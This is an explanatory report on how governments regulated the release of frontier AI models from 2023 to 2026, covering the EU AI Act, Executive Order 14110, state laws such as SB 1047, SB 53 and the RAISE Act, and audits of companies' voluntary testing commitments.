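Italy joined France and Germany in a paper a few days later. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology. Euractiv (2023), which also saw the paper, reported that there would be no sanctions at first, so in practice the codes would initially have been close to a voluntary commitment.

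Neither side could pass the law alone. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that statutory rules for foundation models had no chance of winning a qualified majority in the Council (at least 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population), while Parliament rejected the three governments' alternative.

The Council had accepted provisions on general-purpose AI a year earlier, when they were vague and far from taking effect. By November 2023 the provisions were specific, and Europe had companies that expected to be subject to them. ChatGPT had strengthened the case for regulating these models, but it had also attracted investment into rivals, which increased opposition to regulation.

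The final round began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours, and that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Police use of AI then held up the rest, according to the IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The two sides reached a provisional agreement late on Friday 8 December, though official chronologies usually date it to the 9th.

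All developers of general-purpose models would have to write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of their training material. According to the European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, those whose models posed "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The three governments got part of what they wanted, because developers of the riskiest models could use codes of practice to comply until European technical standards were ready, although these codes now came under a law that carried fines.

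Formal adoption took several more months. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May, according to *Artificial intelligence act*, a chronology by the European Parliament's research service.

### The lag in days

Regulatory lag is the time between a chosen starting event, usually a product's launch, and a chosen government action. The table measures it from the launches of ChatGPT and Facebook.

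| Starting event | Government act | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | Altman testifies to the Senate | 16 May 2023 | 167 days |
| | Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 days |
| | Bletchley summit opens | 1 November 2023 | 336 days |
| | Provisional agreement on the AI Act | 9 December 2023 | 374 days |
| | AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 days |
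| | AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 976 days |
| | Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 days |
| Facebook's launch, 4 February 2004 | Facebook first testifies to Congress | 28 June 2006 | 875 days (2.4 years) |
| | Germany's Network Enforcement Act enters into force | 1 October 2017 | 4,988 days (13.7 years) |
| | Zuckerberg first testifies to Congress | 10 April 2018 | 5,179 days (14.2 years) |

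The usual comparison is between Altman's testimony to Congress, 167 days after ChatGPT's launch, and Zuckerberg's, 14.2 years after Facebook's. By that measure, Congress moved about 31 times faster on AI. But the lag on AI was much longer for more forceful acts. The European Commission had to wait more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch for the power to enforce its rules on models like OpenAI's, and several generations of frontier models came out in the meantime.

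Some governments used binding powers sooner. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI under an existing privacy law to stop processing Italian users' data. China's rules on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, 258 days after the launch.

### Other clocks

The 31-fold gap depends on which start and end points are chosen. Other choices are at least as reasonable, and some give very different results.

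| What is measured | Social platforms | Frontier AI | Platform lag divided by AI lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to chief executive's first testimony | 5,179 days | 167 days | 31 |
| Launch to first hearing at which the company answered for its product | 875 days | 167 days | 5.2 |
| 100 million users to chief executive's first testimony | 3,514 days | about 105 days | about 33 |
| 100 million users to first hearing at which the company answered for its product | 790 days *before* | about 105 days after | Facebook questioned earlier |
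| Launch to chief executive's first testimony, with GPT-3 as the AI launch | 5,179 days | 1,069 days | 4.8 |
| The same, with GPT-2 as the AI launch | 5,179 days | 1,552 days | 3.3 |
| Launch to first major statute in force | 4,988 days | 610 days | 8.2 |
| The same, with GPT-3 as the AI launch | 4,988 days | 1,512 days | 3.3 |
| EU proposal to law in force | 701 days | 1,198 days | 0.6 |

The choice of witness makes the largest difference to the ratio, which falls from 31 to about 5 if the count ends at Facebook's appearance before a House subcommittee in June 2006 instead of at Zuckerberg's testimony. Most of the public could not join Facebook until September 2006. Zuckerberg's testimony is the one people remember, but there is no other obvious reason to prefer a chief executive's appearance.

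The table counts only hearings at which a company had to answer for its own product. If it counted any appearance by any employee, OpenAI's lag would be negative, because Greg Brockman, one of its founders, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 November 2016, six years to the day before ChatGPT's launch. Altman mentioned in 2023 that the company had been to Congress before. The table excludes the 2016 hearing because it was about the promise of AI in general. This distinction is a judgement, and others might draw it differently.

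Measuring each lag from the date the product reached 100 million users adjusts for ChatGPT's much faster growth. Facebook reached that number in August 2008, four and a half years after its launch. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached it in January 2023, about two months after its launch. If the lag ends with the chief executive's testimony, the adjustment explains little of the gap, because it shortens both lags by about a third. If the lag ends with the first company hearing, the result reverses, because Congress questioned Facebook more than two years before the site had 100 million users but questioned OpenAI about ChatGPT only after it had passed that mark.

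The AI clock could arguably start earlier, because ChatGPT was a new way of using a kind of model that OpenAI had been building for years. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version, citing fears of misuse. It opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. A government that wanted to act before the public noticed could have started with either. Altman testified 2.9 years after GPT-3 opened, a slightly longer gap than the one between Facebook's launch and its first hearing. But few people used GPT-3 directly, while Facebook had millions of users by 2006, so counting from GPT-3 is somewhat unfair to the governments.

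The first binding statute is the most useful end point for studying release dates, because a hearing cannot delay a model's release. By this measure, a substantial gap remains under every starting point in the table. Germany's Network Enforcement Act took effect 13.7 years after Facebook's launch, while the AI Act took effect 1.7 years after ChatGPT's, or 4.1 years after GPT-3's. Counting to the date the main duties began (January 2018 in Germany, August 2025 for general-purpose models) reduces the ratio of the Facebook lag to the ChatGPT lag from about 8 to about 5.

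The last row of the table shows that the EU took longer to enact its AI law than its law on platforms. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and the AI Act four months later. The Digital Services Act was in force within two years, while the AI Act took more than three. But the EU started work on AI much earlier in the life of the products, since in the spring of 2021 Facebook was seventeen years old and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

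In the comparisons above, governments legislated on frontier AI roughly three to eight times as fast as on social platforms. The evidence that they also held hearings sooner is weak, because Congress held an early hearing on each technology, and how much earlier it was for AI depends mostly on which witness one counts.

### Counting hearings and bills

Lag measures only the first act of each kind. Counts of legislative activity can show whether governments kept paying attention, and by that measure 2023 was a busy year. On the day Altman testified, Senator Alex Padilla was moving between that hearing and a Homeland Security Committee hearing on the government's own use of AI. Coons announced two more hearings for June and July, on patents and copyright. Blumenthal's subcommittee alone held three hearings on AI oversight in four months. At one of them, he said the mistake on social media was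 "to delay and disregard the danger", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

The most widely used figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. Its 2024 edition counted 181 AI-related bills in the US Congress in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. Mentions of AI in legislatures around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175. The 2025 edition counted 49 AI-related laws passed by US states in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Congress passed no law in 2023 that set conditions on releasing an AI model.

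ChatGPT appeared with a month of 2022 left, so nearly all of that year's 88 bills must predate it. Legislators were already interested in AI before ChatGPT, and their interest roughly doubled afterward.

These numbers should be read cautiously. The method relies largely on searching for terms such as "artificial intelligence", so a bill that mentions AI in passing counts as much as one that would require licenses for frontier models. Introducing a bill takes a member of Congress little effort, and most bills die in committee. A state law against fake election videos counts toward the total of laws but doesn't affect when a company can release a model. The totals also change with the method. The 2025 edition reported 1,557 worldwide mentions for 2023, while the previous edition reported 2,175.

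Counts of bills and laws also leave out much of what governments did in these thirteen months, including Executive Order 14110, the Bletchley Declaration, Italy's order and the White House's meeting with the chief executives. The AI Index has no matching series for social networks in the years after 2004, so the counts cannot show whether Congress gave frontier AI more attention in its first year than it gave MySpace and Facebook in 2006.

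## What the laws say about when a model may be released

Governments wrote rules for frontier AI early, but few apply directly to the decision to release a model. By December 2026, no AI statute in the EU or the United States required developers to get official permission to release a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and lets the European Commission restrict a model or take it off the market. US state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. Two state legislatures voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban took effect.

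### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, and who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They also had to report the results of red-team tests,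 in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour.

Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (roughly, per weight) for each token in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the models on sale when Biden signed the order were probably below the threshold.

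Because companies had to report planned training, officials could have learned of a model many months before its release. But the companies did not have to wait for a reply, and section 4.2 gave nobody the power to refuse permission. If red-team tests showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer could still release it after disclosing the result and describing what it had done in response.

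The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that the order stretched the law too far, because earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. The law does let the government collect information from industry, so a reporting duty was easier to justify legally than a power to block releases would have been.

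In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and he did not need Congress to end it. Within days he also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025).

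### A model's path through the EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Both models in the calculation above would qualify.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that computing power is a convenient test because developers can measure it and know it before training. She warns that it is only a rough screen for danger. Developers can arrange training to stay under the threshold, and better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computation. The AI Act partly deals with this by letting the Commission use other criteria to designate models below the threshold.

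A developer's first duty can arise before training begins. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations already knows that the model will qualify, so it should notify the Commission months before release. The company can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument. The article does not require the developer to hold the model back while the Commission decides.

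The duties on documentation, copyright and training material apply to every general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires developers to share the information that companies building on the model need. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. A well-organised company could meet all these duties without changing its release date.

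*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, sets further duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must include adversarial testing in its evaluation, assess risks across the whole EU, and protect the model against cyberattack. The article covers risks from developing a model and placing it on the market, as well as from its use. So a developer would find it hard to argue that it could release first and assess later, although the article sets no deadline for finishing the assessment.

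"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system, such as a chatbot, and offers that system. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

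The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadline missing from Article 55. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model, its systemic risks and what the developer has done about them. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* adds that the developer should complete the full risk assessment before release and must be able to show why the remaining risks are acceptable.

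Under the Code, a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and supply the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve either report. The Code also affects how a company may choose to release a model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists giving access in stages among the possible safety measures.

The drafters, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can decline to sign but must then show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta therefore has no agreed date for filing a report,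 though it has the same legal duty as the others to assess and reduce risks.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an escalating sequence of powers that the Commission can use if something goes wrong. It can first ask for documents. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access to the model, including its source code.

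The strongest powers are in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with the request. The maximum fine, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

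Under Article 93, the Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given serious grounds for concern. It can require a model to be restricted or withdrawn without such an evaluation, as long as this is "necessary and appropriate". It is less clear whether the Commission could use the article to stop a model from reaching the market, because it has never tried. A new model is more likely to be held back by the developer's duty to finish its own assessment.

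### Enforcement since August 2026

In the year before it gained its enforcement powers, the European Commission held informal talks with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls such talks "a first tool of choice" and says this would not change in August 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.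 Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

In October the Commission was still drafting the procedure for fines. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. That would give the Commission time to build a case, but a fine imposed years after a model's release would do little to delay the release.

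In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions after safety incidents at both companies. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support the whole range of enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

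By early December, no formal decision to fine a developer or restrict a model under these provisions had become public. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this is weak evidence of whether the Commission will eventually use its powers. But no release delay in this period can be attributed to a Commission order under the AI Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter pre-release rule than the EU's. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage or mass casualties from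 a chemical weapon. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

Even SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a license before releasing a model. The developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state would have had to notice and go to court if it disagreed. But knowing that a judge might later look at the same test results and rule the release illegal could have made companies slower to release a model with worrying results.

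Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be equally or more dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the ban. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer must publish a report about a new frontier model by the day it releases the model, and a large developer must include a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed. SB 53 would not forbid the release even if the assessment found a serious risk.

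SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which can turn a company's promise into an enforceable condition on release. For example, a framework might promise that outside experts will test each new model for biological weapons risks before release. If the company skips the tests to beat a rival to market, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, though some companies might accept that penalty to release first. The company also decides what to promise, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

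The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a frontier model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required large developers to write a safety protocol and put safeguards in place before release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it, and the amendments became law in March 2026.

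The amendments replaced the ban with publishing and reporting duties modelled on California's, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days. It also created an office to supervise large developers, which must file ownership details with it, but this filing doesn't cover the safety of particular models.

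Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that the amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped tests it had promised in its framework, which the public might never learn from the company's own reports. But an annual audit does not have to take place before a release, and at the current pace a developer could launch several models between audits.

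In both California and New York, the legislature voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but after the governor intervened, the final law required developers to publish information instead. The bans would have applied to the decision to release a model, while the laws that replaced them apply mainly to what the developer discloses about that decision.

### Bills in Congress and a promise in Britain

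The most developed federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June 2026. Developers would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and independent organisations overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI models for three years.

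Lawmakers then split the package. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven bills containing most of the package had passed the House Science Committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

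Under the FRONTIER Act, developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Summaries of the bill describe audits and reports but do not mention a permit to release a model.

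Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, supports the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026). If even a supporter thinks the bill's powers apply too late, those powers are unlikely to delay many ordinary releases.

The bill's future became less certain after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was revising it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Tam notes that other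 federal proposals would require evaluation before release or a way to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has enacted none of them.

The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by September 2026, so the AI Security Institute still depended on developers for access. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, included a vaguer version of the promise.

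### A release planned for next week

Suppose it is early December 2026. An American company with annual revenue of $20 billion has finished a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above both thresholds, and wants to release it worldwide next week. It has signed the EU's Code and has sold earlier frontier models in Europe and the United States. The laws require the following first:

- In the EU, the company should have notified the Commission months ago. It must finish its evaluations and risk assessment, put safety and security measures in place, complete its documentation and publish the summary of training material. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim one if it qualifies for extra time.
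- In California, it must publish its report on the model by release day and must have done whatever its own safety framework promises to do before a release.
- In New York, the RAISE Act requires nothing until January 2027.
- In Illinois, the company does not need an audit, because audits begin in 2028.
- At federal level, no AI statute requires anything. Executive Order 14409 invites the company to give the government early access if the model's cyber capabilities qualify, but the order is voluntary on its face.
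- In Britain, no frontier AI law applies.

If the company did the safety work during training, it can release the model everywhere on schedule. No official has to approve it.

Suppose instead that the risk assessment needs another four weeks. The company would have to postpone the European release until January, but could still launch in most other places next week. However, if the company has promised in its own framework to complete the assessment before any release, launching in California without one would break state law. Few companies would want to launch in the rest of the United States without California, so the company would probably postpone the whole American release until January, by which time the RAISE Act would also apply.

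A company's earlier choices matter as much as the thresholds. A developer that makes few promises and tests quickly faces little legal delay outside Europe. In California, a more cautious company can bind itself to a schedule that the state did not set.

### Where each text falls on the scale

Some of these texts never became law or no longer apply, so the table separates what each contains from how far the government got with it by December 2026. The numbers refer to the five-step scale. Step 3 is a duty to report or publish, and step 4 is a condition to meet before release.

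| Text | Status in December 2026 | What must happen before release | Who could stop a release | Step of the contents | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Reports on training and tests, with no approval | Nobody under the reporting rules | 3 | 3 until revoked |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation; a Model Report for Code signatories | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 4, with step 5 powers | 4 |
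| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol and assessment; no release if the risk is unreasonable | A court, at the attorney general's request | 4 | 1 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published report by release day; compliance with the developer's own framework | Nobody expressly; the state can seek penalties | 3 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced before it took effect | Safety protocol and safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | A court, at the attorney general's request | 4 | Never applied |
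| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Publication duties like California's | Nobody expressly; the state can seek penalties | 3 | 3 from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | No audit tied to a release | No release-approval role for auditors | 3 | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Published plans and information; independent review | Emergency powers, in Fathom's account | Mainly 3 | 1 |
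| UK frontier AI bill | Promised, not introduced | No text yet | No text yet | None | 1 |

SB 53 is a borderline case because its report is due by release day. It still fits step 3 better, since most developers can write the report alongside their final tests and the state does not judge whether the model is safe enough.

The AI Act is the only law in the table that has reached step 4, but its text cannot show whether any developer delayed a release because of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies for testing their models for dangerous capabilities by May 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties began, so they might have done much of the work Article 55 requires even without the Act.

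## Whether companies kept their voluntary promises on testing before release

In July 2023, two years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, companies started promising governments that they would test their models. The largest developers can show that they did much of what they promised, but many smaller signatories have little evidence that they did. None of the promises set a minimum time for testing or let anyone outside the company block a release, so a developer could keep its promises without delaying a model.

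### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises, eight commitments to the Biden administration, two of which concern releases. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team every major new model within the commitments' scope, and to publish a report on each significant release that includes the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests.

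The introduction says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before the public gets them, but the eight commitments set no minimum test period and no standard a model must pass, and they give the government no right to object. A company could test a model for three days, publish the results and launch the model the same day without clearly breaking any of the commitments.

The July wording also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company still catching up with OpenAI could therefore launch its own best model without having to test it under the commitment. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House then changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Apple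 became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

In the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, governments encouraged testing but set no conditions. Sixteen companies made a stronger promise at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They undertook to assess risks before deploying a model and to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep the risk below that level, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the unofficial copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

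This promise left each company to decide whether to withhold its own product. The company sets the risk threshold, estimates the risk and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments can contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The Seoul text doesn't specify a test period either, but it does include a deadline that outsiders could check. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

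### Scores against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The mean score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

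The overall scores are a poor guide to testing before release, because only three of the 30 questions concern red-teaming. IBM scored 53 percent overall without earning any of those three points. The companies averaged 35 percent on red-teaming. Seven showed that they did internal red-teaming and eight showed that they used outsiders, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered every kind of risk listed in the commitment, from biological weapons to bias.

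The table gives the results for the seven original signatories. "No" means the researchers found too little public evidence of such testing, though the company may still have done it.

| Company | Overall score | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All listed risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | No |
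| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflection | 37% | No | No | No |

Scoring from public disclosures can understate compliance because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything. A company might test a model thoroughly and not disclose it, or share the results with a government that expects them to stay confidential. Security is especially hard to score because publishing exactly how a company protects its model weights would help people steal them.

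The same method can overstate compliance. The researchers used only the companies' own statements and left out press reports and leaks. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that generate either. The question on red-teaming was yes-or-no, so a company that tested for six months would earn the same point as one that tested for an afternoon.

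Small judgements can also change the results. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which scores zero in the text but gets full marks in the tables.

Wang and colleagues did not always accept companies' published accounts of how they had met the commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only when a company shared something beyond what it published. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that they covered flaws in its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done, but noted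 that the page does not prove the company met their standard.

Even an accurate score would not show that the White House changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. The commitments also describe red-teaming as "essential for building successful products", which gives companies a commercial reason to do it even if the government had not asked.

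### The Seoul deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original Seoul signatories just after their frameworks were due on 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

Some of those companies published their frameworks late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, the list included ten of the original sixteen signatories, among them xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

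Four more companies had joined after the summit, and two of them had published safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight of twenty signatories as having broken their promise, including all three from China. That count treats IBM's and Samsung's documents as not meeting the promise. This seems fair for IBM, given what it had promised, but is more arguable for Samsung if the AI it builds is mostly for its own phones.

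Publishing a safety framework was the easiest part of the Seoul promise to check, but it doesn't show whether a company tests its models properly or would hold one back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what companies had committed to in the twelve published frameworks, scoring each against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

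Those scores are low, but the standard is demanding. The researchers, from the risk management group SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company matching the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so a typical company could make up a good part of its shortfall by copying its peers.

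The frameworks tend to be weakest on how decisions will be made. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say or could veto a release. A promise only to consider a pause is hard to break. This vagueness has started to matter legally because California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

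*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses a partial remedy, in which the company or a firm it hires breaks a broad commitment down into specific controls that a reviewer can check. Reviewers who grade the broad commitment directly have to interpret it, and they might reach different answers. "We test models thoroughly before release" might become a rule that an outside team receives the final version at least fourteen days before launch and that a named executive reads its report. A reviewer could then tell from the dates whether the company had complied. This rule would also set a minimum test period, which the White House and Seoul commitments never did.

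### Retreat from the promise to stop

The most recent large audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On risk assessment, the part of the index that covers testing before release, the top three companies each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four failed.

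The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors do.

There is a serious argument for that condition, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would want well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue.

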